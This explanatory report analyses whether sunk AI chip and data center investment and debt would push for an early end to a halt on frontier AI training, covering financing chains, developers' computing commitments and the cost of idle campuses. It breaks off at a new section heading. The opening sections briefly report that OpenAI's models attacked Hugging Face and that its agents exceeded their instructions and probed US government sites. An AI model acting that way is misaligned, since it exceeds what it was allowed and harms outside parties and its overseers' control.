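# Would idle data centers and sunk AI investment force an early end to a halt on frontier AI training?

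## What is a frontier training halt, and why might invested money shorten it?

A frontier training halt is a stop to training AI models more capable than the best existing ones. A company can halt its own training, a government can order a halt, and states can agree to one by treaty. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, twice paused training on safety grounds, and members of the US Congress drafted bills that would let officials order a stop. Meanwhile, companies and lenders kept committing trillions of dollars to AI chips and data centers, much of it because they expected models to keep improving. Research & Development World reported in June 2026 that Goldman Sachs expected about $7.6 trillion of such spending from 2026 to 2031. These investments might end a halt before the reasons for it are resolved.

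### Training, research and use

A large AI model consists of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Training is the automated process that sets them. Computers run the model on data, measure how far its output falls short, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. In one later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the process rewards success. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Customers pay for inference, while developers spend money on training that they hope to earn back later.

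The final training run, which produces the released model, uses only a small part of the research computing that goes into making new models. The rest includes experiments, generating training data, and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to final training runs. A halt that forbade only final runs would therefore free far less computing than one that also stopped the experiments leading up to them.

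Most proposals for a halt would spare narrow models, which developers build for one domain such as protein structure, weather or product recommendation.

Frontier developers need large clusters of chips because training takes so much arithmetic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a 2025 model somewhat behind the best of its day, took roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Denain and Wu put the peak speed of one common AI chip at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and assume that training achieves 15% to 35% of the peak. At 25%, that run would take one chip about 640 years and 5,000 chips about seven weeks. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them close together. Researchers need still more chips for experiments, because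 a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one and they have to test it at scale.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that it split its computing that year about evenly between research and inference. It owned very little of the hardware. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic mostly rent from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and, in most counts, Oracle), and from neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out.

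### Three kinds of halt

When one company halts training alone, it delays its next model, but its existing products and its rivals' work can continue. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, after its models attacked the AI startup Hugging Face. It suspended reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs continued. The company wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Anthropic said at the time that it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

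OpenAI paused frontier training again in September, after further incidents in which its agents (models that act on their own over many steps) went beyond their instructions. The Beijing business daily 北京商报 (2026) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* that ChatGPT and the service that outside software developers use kept running. OpenAI told Condon (2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*) that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards." OpenAI therefore both set the condition for resuming and judged whether it had met it. Anthropic has since delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Landymore (2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

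A government order would stop the training it covered at every company within that government's jurisdiction, but developers abroad could continue, as could work on models outside the order. No US law yet provides for a general halt. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to slow, suspend or shut down models that could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a later bipartisan draft, includes what one sponsor calls "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

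Both of those powers apply to particular models. Another clause of the SAFE AI draft comes closer to a halt on frontier training. It would let a federal AI center require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most other measures would wait 18 months. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," as Condon reported.

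Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a likely cause of human extinction, have drafted a treaty between the United States and China that would stop large training runs and research toward more capable general models in every country that joined. People could still use existing models and build narrow ones, within limits on size and method. Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty "would impose costs on industry and financial markets." They want a treaty because they estimated in 2025 that a halt in the United States alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, which is far less than the treaty would require.

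The three kinds also differ in length. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, while a halt under the treaty draft could last decades. Two weeks without one kind of training barely affects a data center's finances, but a halt of several years could use up much of the working life of its chips.

### Sunk and avoidable costs: a half-built factory

Suppose a company is building a $100 million factory. It has borrowed and spent $60 million when the government bans the factory's planned product for an uncertain period. The $60 million is a sunk cost, because no later decision can recover it (assuming nobody would buy the half-finished building). The $40 million still needed to finish is an avoidable cost, since the company can decide not to spend it.

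The company faces some costs whatever it decides. It owes its lender scheduled interest and repayments, called debt service, of say $5 million a year. The machines it has already installed lose value as they age and as better ones come on the market, and accountants spread that loss over the machines' expected life as depreciation. The company may also have a take-or-pay commitment, which is a promise to pay for a set amount of electricity, say $2 million a year, whether or not it uses the power. Interest, rent, contracted power and loss of value together make up the idle cost, which is what an unused plant still costs its owner or tenant.

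A take-or-pay commitment can also protect a factory's owner. The customer has promised to pay whether or not it takes the factory's output, so the customer bears the loss as long as it stays solvent. An AI developer that has committed to renting computing power is in the same position as that customer.

### The pressure argument

The case that invested money would shorten a halt has four links:

1. A halt idles machines or lowers what they earn.
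2. Someone bears a large loss as a result.
3. Those who lose can influence whoever controls the halt.
4. Their influence outweighs the reasons for halting.

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, reached a milder conclusion in May 2026. He expects that even a moderately effective pause would cost enough to create "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause," but he does not claim to know whether that pressure would succeed. The argument needs every link to hold, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each of the four links had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would hold about 41% of the time.

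A halt might put little financial pressure on data center owners if other uses took up the freed computing at close to the old price. There is some reason to think they might. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to frontier developers, and McCluskey's model assumes that cheaper computing would draw in more inference. SpaceX already rents some of its data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, so capacity can change hands. But both tenants are frontier developers, and a halt that covered everyone would shrink their needs at the same time. Better evidence would be rental prices and the share of chips in use after several large developers had cut back together.

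How much the loss matters depends on who bears it. A hyperscaler with big profits from other businesses might write off a bad year, but a neocloud with debt payments due and no tenant could fail within months. The second link would fail if contracts and balance sheets showed the losses landing mostly on companies able to absorb them. OpenAI alone has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, by Epoch AI's count. The loss would fall first on OpenAI for any contracts that are take-or-pay, and on its suppliers for any that it can cancel.

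Investors facing losses can influence a halt most directly when a company has halted on its own, because its managers control the halt and answer to its investors. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive said that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised prospective shareholders to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow the company's product releases. Both articles suggest that people on the company and investor sides know this pressure could arise, but neither is evidence that investors have forced a company's decision.

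Under a government order, those losing money would have to persuade officials or legislators to end the halt. Under a treaty, an American lender could lobby Washington but would have little influence over Beijing. Persuading Washington might be enough, though, because either government's withdrawal could end the treaty. Evidence against this link would be cases in which those with large losses asked whoever controlled a halt for relief and didn't get it.

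People who lose money from a halt may be unable to end it, even if they are well connected, because the reasons for halting may be too strong. The most useful evidence on this is how long past halts lasted as their costs mounted. OpenAI paused, reported heavy costs, and then paused again, which is slight evidence against the argument that financial pressure would shorten a halt. But these pauses were short, and a company's patience over a few weeks is a poor guide to its patience over years. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a July 2026 commentary, observes that Anthropic filed for a public share offering in the same week that it asked for the world to have the option of a pause. The commentary rejects the charge of hypocrisy, noting that one of Anthropic's safety positions had already hurt the company, but asks what will happen once it has public shareholders. Other pressures would help keep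 a halt in place. McCluskey expects voters worried about their jobs to demand a strong one.

An early end would not by itself prove the argument right. A company might resume because it had fixed the problem that made it stop. It might also resume because a rival was catching up, which would be a reason even for a company with no debts or idle machines.

### Why past spending should not count, and what that leaves

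The main reply to the pressure argument is that past spending is gone whether a halt lasts or ends, so only future costs and earnings should count. The factory's $60 million is no reason to lift the ban, and neither is the interest on it, which the company owes either way. People often stick with projects because of what they have already spent, but a careful owner or legislator would ignore that.

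The reply is correct as far as it goes. It does not show that investment leaves the pressure unchanged, and the factory can show why. Suppose that over its life, after running costs, the factory would earn $150 million from the banned product or $50 million from a permitted substitute. Leave the debt and the electricity contract out of it. The company's best result, counting only money it has yet to spend or earn, is then:

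| | Ban stays | Ban ends | Gain from ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any spending | $0 (it does not build) | $150m − $100m = $50m | $50m |
| After spending $60m | $50m − $40m = $10m | $150m − $40m = $110m | $100m |

The second row doesn't include the $60 million, so the owner commits no fallacy. Yet the owner now has twice as much to gain from ending the ban. Before construction, obeying the ban saved the company the cost of a factory, but once the factory is built, the company can't recover most of that cost.

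Debt makes restarting the plant more urgent. A company that owes $7 million a year for interest and power, and earns nothing, may run out of cash before the ban ends, however good its prospects afterward. If it goes bankrupt, its lenders or a buyer will take over the plant and have the same reason to use it.

AI data centers also create a compute overhang, which is computing capacity that builds up during a halt and that developers could use for training as soon as the halt ends or someone breaks it. Something like it has happened without a halt. When Epoch AI explained why GPT-5 took less computing to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, it noted that data center construction had continued, so growth in training compute "could come back with a vengeance."

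If only the future counts, the sum at stake is the difference between what the machines would earn with frontier training and what they would earn without it. McCluskey projects this difference. In his central case, a two-year pause beginning in 2028 leaves AI revenue that year at $911 billion, compared with $930 billion in 2027 and $1.52 trillion in 2028 without a pause. Nearly all of the loss is forgone growth. His figures assume that markets would otherwise expect economic growth to climb to 30% a year by 2040. Investors who expected much less growth would also have much less to lose from a halt.

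## Who has money at risk in AI computing?

A dollar spent on AI computing usually passes through several companies. A business pays Anthropic to use its models, Anthropic pays Amazon for computing, and Amazon pays a landlord for a building and a chipmaker for chips. The landlord repays a bank. If Anthropic stopped paying, the loss could pass from Amazon to the landlord to the bank, until it reached someone who could absorb it. Adding up all the payments these companies have promised one another would count the same dollar several times and overstate the losses a halt could cause.

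### Chipmakers

In November 2026, Nvidia, the largest AI chipmaker, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the figure a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Data centers supplied about 93% of it, or roughly $108 billion. In a halt, Nvidia would keep the money from chips already delivered and paid for, but customers would reduce or cancel other orders. Nvidia might still owe its manufacturers, because it has to order chips from them well in advance. Its shareholders would take that loss. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion after costs and taxes in the quarter, so it could lose a great many orders before its creditors had reason to worry.

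Broadcom, which helps design Google's custom AI chips (called TPUs), has tied itself more closely to one customer, Anthropic. It supplies chips for Anthropic's use, has agreed to lend Anthropic money to rent them, and has promised to protect some of the banks that finance them.

### Hyperscalers

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, Fortune reported in October. Together they plan to spend as much as $740 billion, though not all of it is for AI. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

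Together with Oracle, they had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The count covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. Because the total spans decades, it isn't comparable to one year's spending.

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for construction out of profits. The Next Web reports that Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

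A halt would affect these companies partly through their own model development and partly through their tenants. At the end of September, Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of about $578 billion, which is revenue that customers had committed to but Amazon had not yet earned. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that Anthropic alone accounts for about 19% of it. Amazon also bought $8.0 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If a halt badly damaged Anthropic, Amazon would lose both rent and the value of its stake. Amazon's shareholders would bear these losses, and its lenders would lose money only if the rest of its business could no longer cover its debts.

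### Neoclouds and loans against chips

A neocloud typically signs a multi-year contract with a large customer, then borrows against the contract and the chips it will buy to fulfill it. A subsidiary often holds both so that the lender can take them if the loan isn't repaid. The customer's payments go first to interest and principal, and the neocloud keeps the rest. In May 2024, the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar led a $7.5 billion loan of this general kind to CoreWeave.

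The lender's safety depends mostly on the customer. Microsoft supplied 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's 2025 share prospectus. If a halt left Microsoft with capacity it didn't need, Microsoft could keep paying for it and bear the loss itself, and CoreWeave and its lenders would still get their money. An AI developer with few other businesses is a weaker customer. If it failed, the neocloud's shareholders would lose money first, and the lenders would have to sell the chips or find another tenant. A general halt would make both harder because other owners would be trying to do the same.

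Some companies that rent out computing power also have customers who can leave. SpaceX's rental deals with Anthropic are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Under the original contract, as PitchBook (2026) describes it, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice during a halt, SpaceX would have three months to find another use for the machines.

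### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's public share offering has made its contracts the best documented of any frontier developer's. It filed its prospectus, known as an S-1, on October 26, 2026. Very different estimates of its computing commitments soon followed from the journalists Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and Forlini, and from the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic then published its own totals in two November amendments, which Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported.

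| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475bn | Kahn | Cloud computing purchases |
| Up to $750bn | Kahn | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| $542–567bn | Forlini | $417bn of deals, plus an estimated $125–150bn for 2028–2031 |
| About $800bn | Mowshowitz | All computing commitments, roughly |
| $895.4bn | Radar Digital | Anthropic's own total, November 2 |
| $900.9bn | EconoTimes | Anthropic's own total, November 10 |

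*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the October prospectus left the total blank but gave several partial figures. On June 30, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchases and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, and it had since added about $245 billion. These figures add up to $832 billion, but that sum is only a rough guide because the measures overlap. Forlini's total includes an estimate for future Google chips that Anthropic excludes from its table of obligations. Forlini also dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, which looks wrong because Global Data Center Hub puts purchase commitments on that date at only $54.6 billion.

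The November 10 figure of $900.9 billion is the one to use. It covers purchases and leases, mostly for computing. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due from 2031 to 2045. Radar Digital reported an estimate that payments without a fixed price, including those for the Google chips, could add $150 billion to $175 billion.

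Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the computing. Sean lists minimum spending of $121.3 billion with Google by 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by 2033. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference.

Anthropic's customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future payments in June, far less than Anthropic had committed to spend. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, Kahn reports, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." During a halt, it could still sell its existing products, but it would have to achieve that growth without a more capable model.

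Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That would cover its scheduled computing payments for a little over two years if it had no revenue and no other costs. It had third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after buying $5 billion of short-term computing, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile of what it expects, according to EconoTimes. A halt of a few months probably wouldn't threaten Anthropic's ability to pay, but a halt of several years might, because its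 average annual computing bill rises to about $117 billion between late 2027 and 2030.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Its announced contracts at the time included $250 billion of computing from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. The total combined firm contracts with plans for construction that had barely started, so OpenAI did not owe the full $1.4 trillion. Epoch AI's figure of about $50 billion for 2026 suggests that most of the spending was still years away. The announcements did not state what OpenAI would owe if it stopped using the capacity, so its suppliers' exposure is harder to judge than that of Anthropic's suppliers.

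### Off-balance-sheet vehicles

Chips for one developer can cost more than a supplier or landlord wants to borrow in its own name. The companies involved can instead set up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to a tenant. The vehicle owes the debt, so neither the chipmaker nor the tenant has to report it as its own borrowing. The tenant still has to pay rent, and under American accounting rules it records the lease on its balance sheet only when the lease starts.

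In October 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a $63 billion vehicle that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* called it one of the largest debt deals of the AI build-out. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), the three banks are arranging the first-lien loan, which gives lenders the first claim on the vehicle's assets. Blackstone is providing the committed part of a second-lien loan, which is repaid only after the first. Broadcom will support the chips' residual value, up to the amount of the first-lien loan.

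Suppose a smaller financing vehicle borrows $80 million on a first lien and $20 million on a second, all to buy chips. The tenant defaults immediately, and the chips sell for $50 million. The first-lien lenders receive all $50 million and lose $30 million, while the second-lien lender loses its entire $20 million. If the chipmaker's support applies after a default, the chipmaker pays the missing $30 million and the first-lien lenders lose nothing. Broadcom's announcement did not give the size of each loan or say exactly when its support would apply.

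Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a plan from earlier in the year that used the same approach. Apollo and Blackstone were seeking lenders for a vehicle of roughly $36 billion that would also lease TPUs to Anthropic, with Broadcom again supporting the senior loans. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could therefore face claims from more than one vehicle at once, just as the vehicles' chips were losing value.

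Tenants sometimes give the guarantee themselves. In October 2025, Meta announced a $27 billion joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl, an investment firm, to build its Hyperion data center in Louisiana. The funds own 80% of the venture. Meta's initial leases last only four years, but it agreed to make a capped payment if it leaves during the first 16 years and the site's value has fallen too far. Meta would bear the first part of that loss instead of the lenders.

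### Suppliers that finance their customers

Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent for chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "breach period" under the agreement. Each quarter's interest is added to the debt. At 9%, $10 billion of notes would grow to about $15.6 billion in five years if Anthropic repaid nothing. The arrangement would reduce Anthropic's need for cash early in a halt, but a financially weaker customer would then owe Broadcom more. Anthropic warned of potential conflicts of interest, according to Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*.

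Anthropic could lose access to other suppliers' money when it most needed it. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so a halt that slowed Anthropic's sales could also cut off some of its financing. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's credit facility becomes available as Amazon delivers computing, so a delay in construction would delay that money.

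If a tenant defaults, the losses fall in a different order in each arrangement:

| Arrangement | First to lose if the tenant defaults | Next to lose |
|---|---|---|
| A hyperscaler rents out its own machines | The hyperscaler's shareholders | The hyperscaler's lenders |
| A neocloud borrows against chips and a contract | The neocloud's shareholders | Lenders, if the chips don't cover the loan |
| A vehicle buys chips with a chipmaker's support | Any shareholders in the vehicle, then second-lien lenders | The chipmaker, then first-lien lenders |
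| A supplier accepts notes in place of rent | The supplier's shareholders | The supplier's lenders |

### Insurers, pension funds and small investors

Blackstone, Apollo and similar firms invest mostly other people's money, much of it from insurers and pension funds. Apollo also owns Athene, which sells annuities to retirees. When an insurer makes a bad loan, its own capital absorbs the loss before its policyholders are at risk. A traditional pension fund can turn to the employer or, for public workers, to taxpayers. People whose pensions depend directly on investment returns bear the losses themselves. Losses from a halt would reach any of these investors only after the tenant, the vehicle's junior lenders and any guarantor had failed to cover them, unless the investors' money was in the junior debt.

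Shareholders have less protection. Anthropic's offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), who could end up with about $16 billion of stock. Others had already invested indirectly. Cape Fear Advisors found one listed fund with about 18% of its assets in Anthropic. Radar Digital reported that Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from a share sale in October. Share prices can fall as soon as investors expect a halt, well before anyone misses a payment, so shareholders would probably lose money first, even if no company defaulted.

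### Would a legal ban excuse payment?

Little in the published terms suggests that a halt would release developers from their contracts, which would immediately shift the loss to their suppliers. Anthropic can leave its Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, according to Sean. It can leave the Microsoft contract over a breach, or cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. None of these exceptions covers a law against training.

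Anthropic's full contracts might contain a clause on changes in the law that outsiders haven't seen. Rijo's list of the 33 exhibits to the prospectus includes a chip lease and several financing agreements, but not the main cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did publish.

Without such a clause, a developer would have to rely on general contract law. American courts can excuse a party when a government order makes performance impracticable, or when events destroy the contract's main purpose. *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944) suggests how hard it would be to get out of a contract this way. A tenant had leased a lot in Beverly Hills to sell new cars, and the federal government then restricted their sale during the Second World War. The California Supreme Court held the tenant to the lease, partly because the lot still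 had value for other business and the landlord had waived the limits on its use. A halt that allowed inference would leave a developer in a similar position, because it could lawfully pay, its supplier could lawfully deliver, and the machines would still have a use. The developer would have a better case if the law shut the data center altogether, or if the contract provided computing only for frontier training.

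### Money spent and money promised

A halt can still stop some of the spending that companies have promised but not yet made. Anthropic spent just $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. Its suppliers and their lenders bear nearly all the sunk cost of its computing.

Anthropic may never have to pay some of the money it has committed. Radar Digital reports that about $213.8 billion of the November 2 total came from agreements that carry usable termination rights or depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, a site or regulatory approval. The SpaceX deals might make up more than half of that if the later ones have the same 90-day exit as the original. But only about $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion then due within a year came from these agreements, so cancellation would save Anthropic little in the first year of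 a halt and much more later.

A binding promise can be worth renegotiating if the supplier hasn't built anything yet. Suppose a developer has promised a landlord $100 million in rent for a data center that will cost $70 million, of which the landlord has spent $10 million. If they cancel, the landlord loses the rent but saves $60 million of construction. A cancellation payment above $40 million would leave the landlord better off than finishing the building (ignoring running costs and interest), and the developer would save up to $60 million in rent. Once the building is complete, the landlord saves nothing by canceling and will want the full $100 million less whatever another tenant would pay.

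The timing of a halt therefore affects how much money is at risk. Anthropic's leases that had not started by June are due to begin between 2026 and 2028, and deliveries for the $63 billion vehicle begin in 2027. Anthropic told investors that it aims to secure buildings early "while deferring larger accelerator investments," or chip purchases. It usually arranges computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so if a halt began soon, many of the most expensive parts would not yet have been paid for. Power commitments are less flexible. Some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements include take-or-pay terms and run for 20 years, compared with five for its chip leases from Broadcom. Global Data Center Hub points out that a gas plant built for these data centers depends on the tenant's ability to keep paying for two decades.

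## What would it cost to leave AI data centers idle?

An idle AI data center costs its owner almost as much as a busy one, because most of the expense is buying the chips and the building. Switching the machines off saves little besides electricity. How much trouble this causes depends on how much the owner borrowed and what the chips will be worth when the halt ends.

### A one-gigawatt campus

A campus with one gigawatt of power for its computing equipment, roughly what a million American homes use, typically costs $44 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). About $30 billion of that buys chips and the servers and networking around them. The other $14 billion pays for the building, cooling, electrical equipment, labor and land. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, similarly estimates that a one-gigawatt campus of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips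 costs up to $47 billion, with the racks making up about 69% of that, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

The yearly cost depends on four more assumptions:

- The hardware loses its value evenly over five years. The largest cloud companies mostly assume five or six, and SiliconANGLE expects faster chip releases to push them toward five.
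- Everything else loses its value over 20 years. (Land usually doesn't, but it is a small part of the total.)
- The owner borrowed 80% of the cost, or $35.2 billion. Lenders typically cover 70% to 80% of the cost of AI chips, according to Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*.
- The interest rate is 8%. CoreWeave paid an average of 7.9% on its debt at the end of September, as Ehsan (2026), in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*, reports. The debt on one site for Anthropic's computing pays 7.75%, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

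| Yearly cost while idle, in $ billions | At 8% interest | At 15% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of hardware | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Depreciation of everything else | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Interest | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 12.0 |

At 8% interest, the campus costs about $26 million a day in the first year, and less after that as the owner repays the loan. The split between hardware and buildings has little effect on the result. If hardware made up only 60% of a $45 billion campus, the total would be about $9.2 billion a year. A separate model from Epoch AI, for a campus that a hyperscaler owns and runs, comes to $8.5 billion a year including electricity, staff and taxes.

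Switching off the campus would save about $0.6 billion a year in electricity under Epoch AI's assumptions: a price of about $83 a megawatt-hour, machines that draw 71% of their full power on average, and another 14% for cooling and other overheads. At $60 a megawatt-hour and constant full power, the saving would be about $0.5 billion. In both cases, idling avoids only about 5% or 6% of the cost of owning and powering the campus. Foxconn expects a much larger electricity bill of $1.3 billion a year, but it puts hardware depreciation at six times that amount. With the same kind of loan, idling Foxconn's campus would avoid about 11% of the cost of owning and powering it. An owner with a take-or-pay power contract would save less.

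### Cash costs and accounting costs

Depreciation is the largest item in the table, but it requires no cash during a halt because the owner has already paid for the chips. In January 2025, Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years. This cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion without changing what Meta had paid for the servers, according to figures Hudson Labs collected from its filings.

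The owner does have to pay interest, rent and contracted power in cash. It also has to repay the loan principal, which doesn't count as an expense in the accounts. Loans against chips usually run for three to five years, according to Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026). If the owner repays the $24 billion it borrowed for hardware in five equal yearly payments, interest included, and pays only interest on the other $11.2 billion, it owes its lenders about $6.9 billion a year, or $19 million a day.

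An owner that bought the same campus without borrowing would still pay for security, upkeep, property tax and any power it had contracted for, and its hardware would still lose value. But no lender could force it to act over a missed payment. With enough income from other businesses, it could wait out a halt of several years, though it would report poor profits.

The hyperscalers come closest to being able to pay for idle data centers with cash from their operations. But spending on construction and equipment at the five largest was on track to exceed that cash in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In a halt, they could cut spending on new chips and buildings, except for those already ordered, and use the cash to cover the costs of idle machines.

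CoreWeave is much less able to absorb the cost of idle data centers. Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* that the company had $846 million of interest costs and only $207 million of operating income in the third quarter of 2026, and ended the quarter with about $46.9 billion of debt. Its position is better than those figures suggest, because operating income is calculated after subtracting depreciation, which is not a cash expense. CoreWeave also expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. But it has to repay principal as well as interest, and it needs its customers to keep paying.

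Lenders leave some margin for bad years. Nishball and colleagues found that before banks lend against chips with a guarantee from Nvidia, they want the project's yearly income after running costs to be at least 1.3 times its debt payments. The example campus would need about $9 billion a year to meet that test, and it could lose 23% of that and still pay its lenders. An idle campus would lose all of it, and the owner would default once its reserves ran out, unless a tenant had promised to pay regardless.

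Nvidia has taken on some of this risk and would bear part of the cost of idle machines. Nishball and colleagues describe guarantees in which Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's chips at preset prices for about six years if other customers don't. In their illustrative example, the guaranteed price averages $2.36 an hour for a chip that would otherwise rent for about $4.00 on a six-year contract. At the lower price, the neocloud could still pay its lenders but would earn roughly nothing for its shareholders.

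### Borrowing at 15%

At 15% interest, the idle campus costs about $12.0 billion a year, or $33 million a day. Yearly payments to lenders rise from $6.9 billion to $8.8 billion.

Investors already demand rates this high from some AI companies. One CoreWeave bond yielded 15% in mid-October, when the average for companies with low credit ratings was 8.41%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). By late November, a CoreWeave bond yielded 18%, and the price of insurance against default implied a more than 70% chance that the company would default within five years, Ehsan reports. Yet in June, the developer Applied Digital had borrowed at 7% to build a data center for CoreWeave, down from 10% the previous November, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026). An interest rate used in a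 calculation like this can therefore be out of date within months.

A jump in market rates doesn't raise the payments on a fixed-rate loan. CoreWeave still pays 9% on the bond that yields 18%. The 18% is what a new buyer would earn by buying the bond at its reduced price and holding it until CoreWeave repaid it. The 15% column therefore applies to an owner that has to borrow again during a halt, either to replace an old loan or to cover missing rent. An owner whose loans have years to run and whose tenant keeps paying could ignore the bond market for a while. Even CoreWeave could still expect to borrow $4.5 billion at 7% to 7.5% in late November, because a contract with Meta backed the loan.

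### How idle chips lose value

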